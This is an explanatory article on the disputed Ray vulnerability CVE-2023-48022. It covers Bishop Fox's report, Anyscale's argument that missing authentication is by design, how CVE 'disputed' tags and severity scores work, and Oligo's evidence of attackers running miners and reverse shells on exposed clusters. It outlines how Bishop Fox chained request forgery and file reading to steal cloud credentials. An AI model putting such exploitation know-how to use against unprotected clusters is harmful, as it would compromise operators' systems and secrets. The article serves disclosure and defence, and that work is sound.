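# The dispute between Oligo and Anyscale over CVE-2023-48022 in the Ray AI framework

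## How Ray runs code, and what a "disputed" CVE is

Ray is an open-source framework for running Python and AI workloads across many machines. CVE-2023-48022, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities called the CVE List, describes how an outsider can run code on those machines through Ray's interface for submitting work. The security firm Bishop Fox reported this in 2023. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, answered that Ray was working as intended, and the entry is tagged "disputed". In 2024 another security firm, Oligo Security, reported that attackers had been using this method for months. The dispute is about what Ray does with code that reaches it, who let outsiders reach it, and what a CVE entry means.

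### How a job runs

The largest AI models do not fit in the memory of one machine. Ray lets a programmer write fairly ordinary Python and spread the work over a cluster, a group of machines that Ray runs as one. Libraries built on the core system include Ray Tune, for finding good training settings, and Ray Serve, for answering requests with a trained model. Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use Ray in production, according to Anyscale material cited in Oligo Security's 2024 report *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*.

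One machine, the head node, runs the control processes for the cluster. The other machines, called worker nodes, join by contacting the head node. The head node also serves the dashboard, a web page for monitoring and debugging the cluster, on port 8265 (a port is a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections). The same port carries the Jobs API, which users use to submit code for the cluster to run.

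To submit a job, the user's computer sends a web request containing a command to port 8265. The command usually starts a Python script, but Ray also accepts other shell commands. Ray runs the command on the cluster, by default on the head node. The script marks some of its functions as tasks for the cluster and can state what each one needs, such as one GPU. Ray's scheduler sends the tasks to nodes with enough free capacity. The workers run the tasks and return the results to the script. The user can follow progress on the dashboard.

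Anyscale is frank about this. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, a company post about a later Ray flaw, wrote that the dashboard and the Jobs API "deliberately execute code that is submitted to them", and added: "That is what Ray is for." In Ray's *Security* guide, the maintainers explain that Ray does not distinguish between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". (A rootkit is hidden software that keeps an intruder in control of a machine; an S3 bucket is a store of files in Amazon's cloud.)

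The Jobs API is also only one of several ways to run code on a Ray cluster. Ray Client, which lets a developer work interactively with a remote cluster, allows the same thing over port 10001. Ray also passes Python objects between machines in a format called pickle, and decoding a malicious pickle can run code. A filter that inspected job submissions for anything suspicious would leave those routes open. The two sides disagree about who should be able to send code to Ray. With several routes, it makes little sense to ask whether Ray should run the code it receives.

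### Who may submit code

Authentication means checking who is making a request, and authorization means deciding what that person may do. When Bishop Fox examined the Jobs API, the API did neither, so anyone who could connect to port 8265 could submit a job. (Ray gained an optional login in late 2025.) Oligo's report describes a lack of authorization, but the more basic gap was authentication, because a system must identify people before it can give them different rights.

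Ray cannot tell whether a request to run code comes from a colleague or a stranger, and by design it leaves that to the environment it runs in. A request that is normal use when a colleague sends it is remote code execution when a stranger does, because the stranger is running commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network.

Anyscale draws Ray's security boundary, the line inside which a system trusts every request, around the whole cluster. The Ray guide says that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". It makes whoever provides the machines responsible for keeping the cluster on a controlled network. Developers are responsible for running only code they trust and for deciding which applications need their own clusters, because Ray does not try to isolate jobs from one another within a cluster. Saglam points out that every host and service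 inside the boundary is in effect authorized to submit work. So an attacker who hijacks one laptop on the office network can take over the cluster, even if nothing faces the internet.

Suppose a university lab runs Ray on a head node and eight GPU machines on a private network, behind a firewall that drops outside traffic. Only lab members' computers can reach port 8265. Students submit training runs without a password, and nobody minds. The lab then moves the cluster to rented cloud machines, and someone opens port 8265 to the internet so that a collaborator abroad can see the dashboard. A stranger who finds the address can now send the same kind of request the students sent, with a different command in it, and Ray will run it. The software and its version have not changed. The lab took Ray out of the environment its makers specified, but it is also true that one firewall change was enough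 to let strangers run commands on the cluster.

### Which address the dashboard listens on

How easily a lab ends up in the second situation depends partly on a network setting. A program that serves a web page has to "bind" to an address, which determines where it listens for connections. If it binds to 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. If it binds to 0.0.0.0, it listens on all of the machine's network interfaces, so any computer that can get traffic to the machine can connect. Whether the whole internet can reach it then depends on firewalls and on whether the machine has a public address.

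Oligo's 2024 statement that "Ray's dashboard always binds on 0.0.0.0" is wrong about Ray's own default. The April 2024 copy of Ray's *Cluster Management CLI* reference, from just after Oligo's report, lists 127.0.0.1 as the default for `ray start`, the command that starts Ray by hand. The Python function that starts Ray has the same default, and the maintainers explain in its reference that this is to prevent access.

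But Oligo's sentence was only about the ready-made templates on GitHub that companies copy to deploy Ray in the cloud. The claim is much more plausible there, because localhost is of little use once Ray runs inside a container, and Ray's own documentation points users to 0.0.0.0 instead. For Docker, which packages a program in an isolated container, the documentation's dashboard page lists the address as a required parameter and uses 0.0.0.0 as the example. A container has its own localhost, so even the machine hosting it can't reach a dashboard listening there. For Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, Ray's configuration guide recommends 0.0.0.0 "for most use-cases" and adds that future versions might set it by default. The guide had the same wording in April 2024.

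Ray's documentation did not always put security warnings next to the settings that needed them. In the April 2024 list of options for `ray start`, the option that opens Ray's debugger to other machines has a note that this is safe only behind a firewall, but the option that opens the dashboard, and with it the Jobs API, does not. The Kubernetes recommendation has no such note either. The current Ray dashboard guide does have a box headed "Danger" that warns against exposing the dashboard publicly without authentication. It also explains how to view the dashboard from a laptop through an encrypted SSH tunnel. The laptop then needs access only to the head node's SSH port, so port 8265 can stay closed to other machines.

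Setting 0.0.0.0 does not by itself put a cluster on the internet. In the sample Kubernetes configuration, the dashboard is behind a ClusterIP service, which only programs inside the same Kubernetes cluster can reach. Outsiders can connect only if someone adds a load balancer or another gateway. Alibaba Cloud's *local access ray dashboard* guide warns customers against doing this because the dashboard has no built-in authentication or authorization. On a single cloud machine with a public address, a container that publishes the port and a permissive firewall rule are enough to expose the dashboard.

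Operators usually took the last step in exposing a Ray cluster, but the first step often came from Ray's documentation or someone else's template. In August 2026 Saglam told users to search their cluster configurations, container images and Helm charts (reusable bundles of Kubernetes settings) for 0.0.0.0 where nothing requires it. This sensible advice implies that people may have the setting without knowing it. Oligo doesn't break down how the exposed clusters it found came to be open, so the proportions are unknown. Its researchers report that the industry experts they spoke to had not heard of the Jobs API inside the dashboard. Someone who opens a port to share graphs, unaware that the same port accepts commands, has not really chosen to allow remote code execution.

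### How an entry gets into the catalogue

The CVE Program started in 1999. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it with sponsorship from the US Department of Homeland Security. The program gives each publicly known vulnerability its own number so that people know they are discussing the same one. An entry contains little beyond that number, a short description and references to public reports.

Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers and write the entries. By January 2026 there were nearly 500, including software vendors, open-source projects, research firms and national response teams. A person who finds a flaw asks the authority that covers the product, which is often the vendor itself. MITRE is an authority of last resort, which handles what no other authority covers, and it writes its descriptions from public third-party reports, as the CVE Program's *Frequently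 Asked Questions* page explains. A vendor therefore cannot veto an entry. The Ray entry's page in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), lists MITRE as the source and 28 November 2023 as the publication date.

The rules in force on that date, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020), did not strictly define a vulnerability and mostly let each authority, including MITRE, decide what counted as one. In May 2024, the program's board approved the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.0*, under which authorities should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) are more specific. Under them, authorities should count defaults that enable direct exploitation, may exempt defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known, and should not count well-documented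 changes that an authorized user makes away from the default.

These later rules do not apply retroactively, and they would support conflicting conclusions about Ray even if they did. Binding the dashboard to 0.0.0.0 is a documented departure from the default. But Ray ran without a login by default, and the lack of a login is what gives strangers access.

### Severity scores and scanners

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs, republishes CVE entries and adds information to many of them. One addition is a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score combines how easily an attacker can use a flaw with how much damage follows. Take a flaw that works over a network, with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by the victim, and that gives the attacker full power to read data, change it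 and shut the system down. Version 3.1 of the system assigns a number to each of these properties:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.89$$

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times (1 - 0.44^3) \approx 5.87$$

The sum is 9.76, which the system rounds up to 9.8. That is the score Oligo reports for the Ray entry.

The calculation ignores how many clusters are open to the internet and whether any particular one is, so the lab's cluster scores 9.8 whether it is behind its firewall or outside it. NVD's *Understanding Vulnerability Detail Pages* cautions that the score "is not a measure of risk". That distinction matters a great deal for this flaw because its danger depends almost entirely on where the software is deployed.

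Another addition is a machine-readable list of affected products and versions. Many scanners compare such lists with an inventory of an organization's installed software, a use that NVD staff describe in their account of the process. Such a scanner can detect Ray 2.8.0 on a machine, but it cannot determine from the version number whether strangers can reach port 8265. If its database omits the entry, it reports nothing. Oligo's main complaint in 2024 was that scanners missed this entry. The added data can also be inaccurate. The Ray entry is labeled as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, although its description is about running code through the Jobs API.

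### What the "disputed" tag means

The "disputed" tag records a disagreement, and the CVE Program does not rule on who is right. A clarification published in early 2024, as quoted by Oligo Security, lists accuracy, completeness, and "whether the bug in question is, in fact, a security hole at all" among the possible grounds for a dispute (CVE Program, 2024). MITRE staff had earlier noted in the CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues* that one person's vulnerability is "another person's intended functionality". The program advises people to read the references or ask the vendor.

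That is close to an example in the CVE Program's (2022) formal dispute policy, in which an authority of last resort publishes an entry from an independent researcher's report and the vendor believes the technology "is behaving as intended". If the evidence does not settle the matter, the vendor may dispute the entry. It sends its reasons to the responsible authority, which should acknowledge them within three business days and normally decide within five more. A party that dislikes the outcome can appeal to higher authorities, ultimately to a Council of Roots, a group of the program's senior authorities whose decision is final. Some entries carry the "disputed" tag from the day they are published.

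The description in Ray's CVE entry includes Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray's documentation rules out use beyond "a strictly controlled network environment". Anyone who opens the entry can therefore read both the claim and the objection, but people who rely on software that only filters on the "disputed" tag see neither.

In January 2026, only 126 of the 31,103 CVE entries with a 2023 number had the "disputed" tag, about 0.4%, according to a count by CVE Board member Tod Beardsley in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). The program had withdrawn another 17 after a dispute. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, and board members have acknowledged in the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* that the policy still doesn't work well for entries that stay disputed permanently. Ray's entry still had the tag after the NVD's December 2025 update, two years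 after publication.

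## 2023: Bishop Fox's report and Anyscale's answer

Testers at Bishop Fox (2023) found the problem on 22 August 2023 and contacted Anyscale on 28 August. According to their timeline, Anyscale acknowledged the vulnerabilities the next day. Given what Anyscale wrote later, it was probably confirming receipt of the report rather than agreeing with it. Bishop Fox allowed 90 days before disclosure and published on 27 November. Anyscale replied publicly on 30 November and on 1 December released Ray 2.8.1, which included several fixes but did not add a login.

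### What Bishop Fox found

The advisory covers Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 and describes three flaws, all of which Bishop Fox rated critical. One of them, CVE-2023-48022, is the lack of a login, which meant a stranger could use the Jobs API to run operating system commands, read the output and delete other people's jobs. The testers also ran commands through Ray Client, a variation they believed nobody had disclosed before.

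The other two flaws were more ordinary programming mistakes, and an attacker could exploit either without logging in. A part of the dashboard that fetched logs would send a request to any web address a visitor gave it (server-side request forgery, CVE-2023-48023). Another part would return any file that the account running the dashboard could read (CVE-2023-6021).

The damage could spread beyond the cluster. In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, Ray's machines had full permissions over Amazon's virtual machine and file storage services by default. The testers used the request forgery to steal the credentials for those permissions, then changed the startup settings of an existing machine so that it connected back to them with administrator rights. They used the file-reading flaw to get the private key that the cluster's machines use to log in to one another. An intruder who could submit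 jobs could try to steal the same cloud credentials without either flaw.

Ray's documentation did describe an authentication mode, mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates, but it was off by default. Bishop Fox also found no permission model behind it, so an administrator who turned it on still could not give someone read-only access to the dashboard. In the university lab's case, the collaborator abroad who only wanted to look at graphs would also have been able to run code.

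### Other people had found it too

Protect AI, a security company, runs huntr, a platform that pays researchers for reports of flaws in AI software. Protect AI had told Anyscale about the request forgery and the file-reading flaw before Bishop Fox did. Bishop Fox learned this only near the end of its 90 days. Protect AI (2023) published its findings on 16 November, in a report that also covered serious flaws in two other machine learning tools, MLflow and H2O-3. The company released a module with the report for Metasploit, a standard attack-testing toolkit, that ran commands through Ray's Jobs API, but the company did not list the missing login as a vulnerability.

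The company gave its reasons the following year, in Protect AI's *ShadowRay*. Sierra Haex, a researcher working with Protect AI's team, had found that Ray allowed remote code execution without authentication. The Ray maintainers classified the team's findings as informational because they followed from Ray's architecture. Protect AI did not issue CVE numbers for everything it had found, "out of respect for the maintainers' wishes", though it remained convinced of the risk.

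Another researcher, Bryce Bearchell, sent huntr two reports about the missing login during the same period. Both were closed because Anyscale said the behavior was by design. This was consistent with huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, which state that the platform will generally respect a maintainer's request not to issue a CVE but may overrule it if the flaw is a significant risk to many users. Bearchell also reported a variant on 30 August that used a different Ray interface, on port 52365.

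At least three parties reported the missing login, but only Bishop Fox's report received a CVE number. Bishop Fox bypassed huntr and reported directly to Anyscale, and MITRE issued CVE-2023-48022. Whether a report received a number seems to have depended more on the reporting route than on any technical difference between the reports.

### Anyscale's argument

In Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company responded to five CVE entries at once, those from Bishop Fox and those from huntr.

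| Entry | What an outsider could do without a login | Ray 2.8.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2023-6019 | Run commands by hiding them in a dashboard web address | Fixed |
| CVE-2023-6020 | Read files through the dashboard's folder of static content | Fixed |
| CVE-2023-6021 | Read files through the log interface | Fixed |
| CVE-2023-48022 | Run code by submitting a job | Unchanged |
| CVE-2023-48023 | Make the dashboard send web requests to other systems | Fixed |

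Anyscale wrote that it had fixed four of the five issues, and that two of the fixes went into Ray 2.8 before the CVE entries appeared. But OSV's *CVE-2023-6019* and NVD's *CVE-2023-6020* both list 2.8.1 as the first fixed version, and Bishop Fox lists 2.8.0 as affected by the flaws it reported.

Anyscale called all five "bugs rather than vulnerabilities", arguing that Ray is meant to run arbitrary code remotely as a service. Anyone who can exploit CVE-2023-6019 by sending the dashboard a malformed address with hidden commands can also submit the same code as a normal job. Anyscale fixed the bug but argued that, because the dashboard is inside the security boundary, the bug gave such a person "no additional privilege".

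By contrast, Anyscale did not consider the missing login "a vulnerability, or even a bug". It placed the security boundary outside the cluster, so the operator was responsible for keeping untrusted machines away, and everyone who got through was entitled to run code. In its view, a login would be a second check on people the operator had already let in.

Anyscale also said it had "very seriously" considered adding a login as a precaution, but decided against it for fear that users would trust it too much and neglect their networks, leaving them with only "the facade of security". It acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised authentication in a future release as defense in depth, an extra layer in case another fails, though it still didn't think organizations should rely on it. Anyscale released the feature in November 2025, almost two years later.

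### Does the argument work?

For the four fixed bugs, the claim about privileges is mostly right. Bishop Fox's own tests support it, since a stranger who could submit jobs could already run commands and try to get the same credentials. The exception would be if the lab put a proxy in front of the dashboard that let the collaborator view pages but blocked job submissions. A flaw in the log pages would then give the collaborator something the lab had tried to withhold.

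The same reasoning does not apply to the missing login. People who reach the dashboard can already run code because Ray doesn't require a login. Fixing CVE-2023-6019 doesn't change that, but adding a login would stop strangers from running code. Their existing ability to run code therefore can't show that the missing login is harmless. Anyscale has to argue separately that the security boundary belongs outside the cluster, which is a decision about who should be responsible for security and can't be settled by examining the code.

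The argument is sound as long as the perimeter works. If the lab's cluster sits behind a firewall that admits only lab members, all of whom may run code, the missing login doesn't let anyone do anything new. But the argument doesn't cover users who don't know that they have to build a perimeter, or who wrongly think they have one. Bishop Fox judged Ray by its default configuration, in which a critical function had no authentication, and considered even exposure to a local network dangerous. In Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* (2023), Berenice Flores Garcia of Bishop Fox said that an attacker needed only network access to the ports and some basic Python.

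Users who knew about the problem could still find it hard to solve. On Ray's forum, a user running version 2.6 on a few GPU machines started a thread called *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*. The user had read the documentation and was trying to follow it. They understood that any computer able to connect could run code, and had turned the dashboard off. A firewall rule would need administrator rights, and they would have to work out which ports to protect, so they tried to make Ray listen only on localhost. Ray switched to the machine's public address. When they gave it a private address instead, another machine could still connect, because the process that coordinates the cluster was listening on every network interface. The user eventually blocked that one port but worried about the rest, considered TLS "overkill" for a simple setup, and asked for something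 "safe-by-default". One user's experience doesn't show how common these problems were.

The worry about a facade of security is reasonable, but it applies to a fairly narrow group of people who would build a good perimeter without a login and a worse one with it. Someone with no perimeter at all is better off with a login, even one they trust too much. The Ray project had also taken this risk before, when an early version of its security page offered an optional password for Redis, the database that Ray then used for coordination. The page warned that the password did not replace a firewall, but conceded that running Ray on a secured network "is not always feasible". Anyscale's commercial service also had logins before open-source Ray did, as *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) later acknowledged, so the company evidently saw some value in them.

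Bishop Fox and Ray's maintainers disagreed about whether Ray itself should change, but they gave operators nearly the same interim advice. Bishop Fox advised users to run clusters on isolated networks and to control access by other means, such as an SSH bastion host (a guarded machine that everyone has to log in to first). If people outside the network needed the dashboard, it suggested a reverse proxy, a server that sits in front of the dashboard and can require a login. Ray's maintainers also recommend isolated networks and external authentication.

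### The CVE entry

MITRE reserved the CVE number on 13 November and published the entry on 28 November, one day after the advisory and two days before Anyscale's post. The change history in CVEfeed's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) shows that the description already included the vendor's objection that the report was "irrelevant". Anyscale's post does not use that word, but Garcia did in the Dark Reading article of the same day, when she summarized Anyscale's position in almost the same words as the entry. The entry's version of Anyscale's position may therefore be a paraphrase that came through Bishop Fox, although Garcia could also have been repeating the entry.

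The "disputed" tag probably dates from the first day too. It reached the NVD only on 21 March 2024, according to the CVEfeed history, but GCVE's (2023) copy of the related entry, CVE-2023-48023, has the tag in a section that MITRE had not changed since 28 November 2023. If MITRE treated the two entries alike, which seems likely, it recorded the dispute before Anyscale published its case. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still listed the entry for the missing login as disputed as of October 2026.

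NIST staff added the 9.8 score on 4 December, along with a list of affected versions that included only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two Bishop Fox had named. The versions between them had no login either, nor did Ray 2.8.1, which was already out. A scanner that matched version numbers against this list would not have flagged Ray 2.8.1, even if it included disputed entries. GitHub's version of the entry, which OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) reproduces, covers every release up to 2.49.2, but GitHub did not review it until September 2025.

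Anyscale accepted the request forgery, CVE-2023-48023, as a bug and fixed it, yet NVD's *CVE-2023-48023 Detail* has a "disputed" label, a score of 9.1 and the same note that the vendor considers the report irrelevant. Probably nobody asked MITRE to revise the entry after the fix. Anyone who skips disputed entries will miss a flaw that has had a patch since December 2023.

Bishop Fox also swapped the two CVE numbers in its original advisory, using 48022 for the request forgery and 48023 for the missing login, and Dark Reading printed them that way. Bishop Fox corrected this on 4 December. NIST staff classified both entries the same day, 48023 at 18:30 according to ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2023-48023* (2023) and 48022 at 18:46 according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023). They filed both as server-side request forgery, whereas Bishop Fox classes the missing login as "Missing Authentication for Critical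 Function".

The swap may explain the error, since an analyst who looked up 48022 in the uncorrected advisory would have found it under request forgery. This is an inference, and it doesn't fit perfectly, because an analyst who relied on the swapped numbers throughout would have filed 48023 as missing authentication. However, the description of 48023 mentions request forgery, which could have led the analyst to file it as that instead. Another possibility is that someone carried the label over from one entry to the next, sixteen minutes later.

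CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the same label to MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), and GitHub's entry also has it. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-48022* attributes the flaw to "insufficient input validation". This is misleading, because a stranger's job submission can be valid input, which better validation would not stop.

### The new warning in Ray's documentation

In its 4 December update, Bishop Fox credited Anyscale with adding a documentation warning about exposing Ray's services without extra security controls. The security page had already set out the basic position by 28 November, when Dark Reading quoted its sentence about Ray expecting "a safe network environment" and trusted code. That sentence described Ray's assumptions but didn't explain what would happen if they were false.

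By April 2024 the page was much more direct. Ray's maintainers told users to be "extremely careful" about what could access a cluster, and said that anyone who could access the ports of the dashboard, Ray Jobs or Ray Client could "execute arbitrary code on your Ray Cluster". It's unclear how much of this dates from December 2023. The change history of Ray's *SECURITY.md* (2022) shows that Philipp Moritz revised the security documentation on 26 March 2024 "to be more precise" about those three services, so the most direct sentences may have been added almost four months after Bishop Fox's report.

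## 2024: Oligo finds attacks and calls the flaw a shadow vulnerability

On 26 March 2024, four months after Bishop Fox published its advisory, three researchers at Oligo Security reported that attackers had been breaking into Ray clusters on the public internet, stealing credentials and using the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers were Avi Lumelsky, Guy Kaplan and Oligo's co-founder and chief technology officer, Gal Elbaz. They named the flaw and the attacks ShadowRay. Anyscale and Bishop Fox had been arguing about what a stranger could do to an exposed cluster, and Oligo now had evidence of actual attacks.

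### What the intruders did

Ray's dashboard displays a cluster's job history, so anyone who can open the dashboard can see what earlier visitors ran. Most of the clusters that Oligo identified already had cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells on them. (A reverse shell is a connection that a hacked machine opens to the attacker, who can then type commands on it. Firewalls often block incoming connections but let outgoing ones through.)

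Some of the miners ran only in memory and left no file on disk. Miners usually send their work to a shared server called a mining pool, and the commands that started these miners included the attackers' account names. Oligo looked up one account on a pool's public leaderboard, where it ranked 148th out of 3,216. That account may also have used hacked machines unrelated to Ray.

Oligo found credentials on the clusters that were more valuable than the computing time, including passwords for production databases, private SSH keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack. Many clusters ran with full administrator rights. Job histories show that intruders read the file of password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack elsewhere. For most of the rest, Oligo describes what an attacker could have done, such as draining a Stripe account or replacing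 a company's model on Hugging Face, but doesn't report that any of this happened. The owners still had to assume that intruders had copied everything, since administrator rights would have let them.

### When the attacks began

The oldest reverse shell that Oligo found in a job history ran on 5 September 2023. Bishop Fox had contacted Anyscale eight days earlier and published almost twelve weeks after the shell ran. Several people independently noticed the lack of a login that summer, and anyone who read about the Jobs API could have worked it out, so the timing doesn't imply that Bishop Fox's report leaked.

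Oligo gives a second, weaker piece of evidence for the same date. The first miner it noticed was installed on 21 February 2024, but public records showed that the associated IP address had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September. An open port shows that a service was running but doesn't show that anyone had broken in.

Oligo published its post a little under seven months after 5 September, which it rounded up to "at least 7 months". Only some of the machines had been compromised for that long. MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers operate, also dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024, but it cites only Oligo's post, so it isn't independent confirmation.

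### What Oligo could and could not see

Oligo doesn't fully explain how it searched, but its screenshots and descriptions suggest that the researchers looked at internet-facing dashboards from outside, read the job histories and the output of running programs, and then traced the attackers' servers and accounts through public records. This is good evidence that strangers ran code through Ray, but much weaker evidence of how many clusters they hijacked.

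The method misses clusters that an attacker reached from inside a company's network. It can also miss intruders who hid their activity by deleting jobs, which the Jobs API let anyone do. Oligo doesn't say whether it excluded honeypots, decoy machines that researchers leave open to attract attackers, so its findings may include some. Nobody knows how many Ray clusters existed, so the findings can't show what share of operators had made this mistake.

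Oligo thought the attackers were "probably part of a well-established hacking group", citing the scale of the attacks and the chain of events. It had also seen the same patterns on different clusters. But the attackers used free public tools, including a script from an open repository and a security testing service, so shared techniques are weak evidence of a single group.

### How many clusters, and how much money

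Oligo gave several figures, and they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where Oligo gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thousands | Servers that attackers had compromised | Headline |
| Thousands | "Companies and servers" open to attack | Summary |
| Hundreds | Companies open to attack | Introduction |
| Hundreds | Clusters that attackers had compromised | Body of the post |
| About 500 | Exposed IP addresses | Statement to TechTarget |

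TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* gives the last figure, along with the Oligo team's comment that 500 addresses "could equate to hundreds of organizations". The headline can be consistent with this because a cluster contains many machines, so 300 clusters of ten machines each would make 3,000 servers. But Oligo published no count of servers, and its figures don't support thousands of companies.

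News reports differed in which of these numbers they used. SecurityWeek's *Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Hundreds of Clusters* used the best-supported one, while The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* used the least supported in its headline. VentureBeat went further and reported that attackers had exploited the AI workloads of thousands of companies.

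Oligo also estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars. This is a price for hardware, and it doesn't measure what victims lost or what attackers earned. Oligo doesn't show the calculation, but it does quote a top rental price on Amazon's cloud of $858,480 per machine per year, or $98 an hour. At that price, a billion dollars would rent

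$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{858{,}480} \approx 1{,}165$$

of the most expensive machines for a year. The compromised machines were unlikely to all be of that kind. The one GPU model that Oligo names from a hacked machine, Nvidia's A6000, is a workstation card that costs far less than the chips in Amazon's most expensive machines. The Record dropped the "might have been" and gave nearly a billion dollars as the value of the compromised machines. The writers of Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks* were "not entirely convinced of the relevance" of Oligo's damage figures, which seems right. The job histories are much better evidence of harm.

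### The "shadow vulnerability" argument

Oligo's larger claim is about why so many operators had not noticed. It calls CVE-2023-48022 a shadow vulnerability, a weakness that attackers can use but that scanners do not report. The argument runs like this:

1. Anyscale contests the report, so the CVE entry has a "disputed" tag.
2. Many databases and scanners leave out disputed entries.
3. Security teams that rely on those tools see nothing wrong and don't know they should check.
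4. Meanwhile, deployment templates and Ray's Kubernetes guide encourage people to make the dashboard listen on every network interface, so some clusters end up within reach of strangers.

The last step is partly right, though the surrounding network still has to let outsiders in.

Oligo's main example of the second step was OSV, Google's database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. OSV did not have the entry in March 2024, and Oligo asked its maintainers why. *Google's OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories* (Leitschuh, 2025) confirms that the "disputed" tag kept the entry out. The code that converted NVD entries for OSV treated "disputed" as "withdrawn". Andrew Pollock, who wrote that code, said this was meant to reduce false alarms, and acknowledged that it came from confusing disputed entries with rejected ones. Leitschuh raised the problem with the maintainers in August 2025,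 about seventeen months after Oligo's post, and a one-line change brought back more than 500 entries, including MITRE's entry for Ray.

The "disputed" tag explains less about why teams might have missed the flaw in other databases. MITRE's entry had been in the NVD since 28 November 2023, so teams that read the NVD directly could have found it there. Leitschuh writes that GitHub's database had the same problem as OSV, but the copy of the advisory in GitHub's *ghsa-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) suggests a different problem. GitHub had published the advisory and rated it critical but had not reviewed it, and the advisory's list of affected packages was empty. A tool that searched that list for Ray would have found nothing, whether or not the CVE was disputed.

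CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The Ray flaw was still missing from it in October 2025. Leitschuh attributes this to CISA's rule that an entry needs a clear action for organizations to take. Anyscale had issued no patch, though closing a port also seems like a clear action. VulnCheck, a company whose similar list requires only a CVE number, had added the flaw in August 2024.

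Oligo wrote that "many scanners" ignore disputed entries, but didn't name any that it tested. Kime (2024) reports in *ShadowRay Vulnerability* that some products omit disputed entries, some offer optional checks, and some report them as a different type of problem. Neil Carpenter of Orca Security told Kime that Orca's product treated the Ray flaw as a configuration risk, because customers could fix it by changing a setting and had no update to install. Protect AI complained that many professional scanners had no checks for the AI tool flaws it had been publicizing, most of which were undisputed, so some of the gaps in scanner coverage were probably due to neglect of AI software.

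MITRE published the CVE entry twelve weeks after the first attack that Oligo found, so the entry's "disputed" tag can't be the reason anyone missed the attacks during those weeks.

### Would an alert have helped?

If the university lab's scanner had included the entry, an alert based on Ray's version number would have looked the same before and after someone opened port 8265. The scanner also could not have identified a safe version, because every version lacked a default login. An administrator who gets the same alert for months, with no update to install, may well start to ignore it. Orca's approach makes more sense for this flaw, since the danger depends on who can reach the port.

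But the lab could still have learned something from an alert. The person who opened the port wanted to share graphs, and would have learned from the CVE entry that the port also accepts commands. Security teams could also have checked disputed entries by hand without much work. The disputed tag is rare enough that someone could study a year's disputed entries in a few days, Tod Beardsley of the CVE Board wrote for runZero.

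None of this settles whether Ray should have had a login. Someone can accept Anyscale's view that operators must secure the network and still want every database to list the flaw, so that operators find out about it. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* took roughly this position in 2024. Google rated the flaw high severity and warned customers that it "may not show up in vulnerability scanners" although attackers were using it. Google also said that securing Ray on customers' own cloud machines fell under "shared responsibility", and recommended trusted networks and an added login. OSV, which Google also runs, still omitted the entry at the time.

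Carpenter told Kime that if Ray was not going to have a login, it could at least block connections from outside the local subnet by default, and he found it "disappointing" that the maintainers disputed the CVE. Ray's default for the dashboard was already stricter than that, so his criticism applies better to the container setups where people had to change that default.

### Anyscale's reply

An Anyscale spokesperson told TechTarget that the company had notified all its customers that they were unaffected and that, to its knowledge, none had reported related malicious activity. In its summary line, TechTarget broadened this to "no reports of exploitation", but Oligo had reported exploitation to Anyscale. Anyscale's customers used hosted clusters that already had authentication, so the lack of reports from them is little evidence about people who ran the free software themselves.

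Anyscale acknowledged this in a post on 27 March, the day after Oligo's. It described the victims as "misconfigured" open-source clusters and repeated that its hosted clusters were not affected. It also released a tool for checking whether a cluster was open to the internet. The user runs a script on one of the cluster's machines that lists the ports Ray is using, and an Anyscale server then tries to connect to those ports from outside. If it succeeds, the user gets a warning. Ray's maintainers wrote in the tool's instructions that a true positive means "an extremely unsafe configuration" and that the user should shut the cluster down immediately.

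Anyscale acknowledged the tool's limits. If the lab's router forwarded outside traffic from port 9000 to the dashboard's port 8265, the server would test 8265, fail to connect and report no open ports, although strangers could still get in through 9000. If the lab instead put a login page in front of the dashboard on port 8265, the tool would still give a warning, because it doesn't check what is listening or whether a password is required. The release added no login, although TechTarget called it an "authentication tool", and it couldn't detect whether someone had already broken in. It helped only people who had heard of the problem and decided to run the tool, which was the difficulty Oligo had described.

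### Two explanations for the missing login

Oligo and Anyscale gave different reasons for Ray's lack of a login. Anyscale wrote in its *Update on Ray CVEs* that users might trust a login too much and neglect their networks. According to Oligo, Anyscale regarded the missing login as "technical debt" (work put off that will have to be done later) and had postponed adding one because it was complex and might break existing users' setups. Oligo cites only Anyscale's home page for this, so the explanation may have come from conversations between the two companies.

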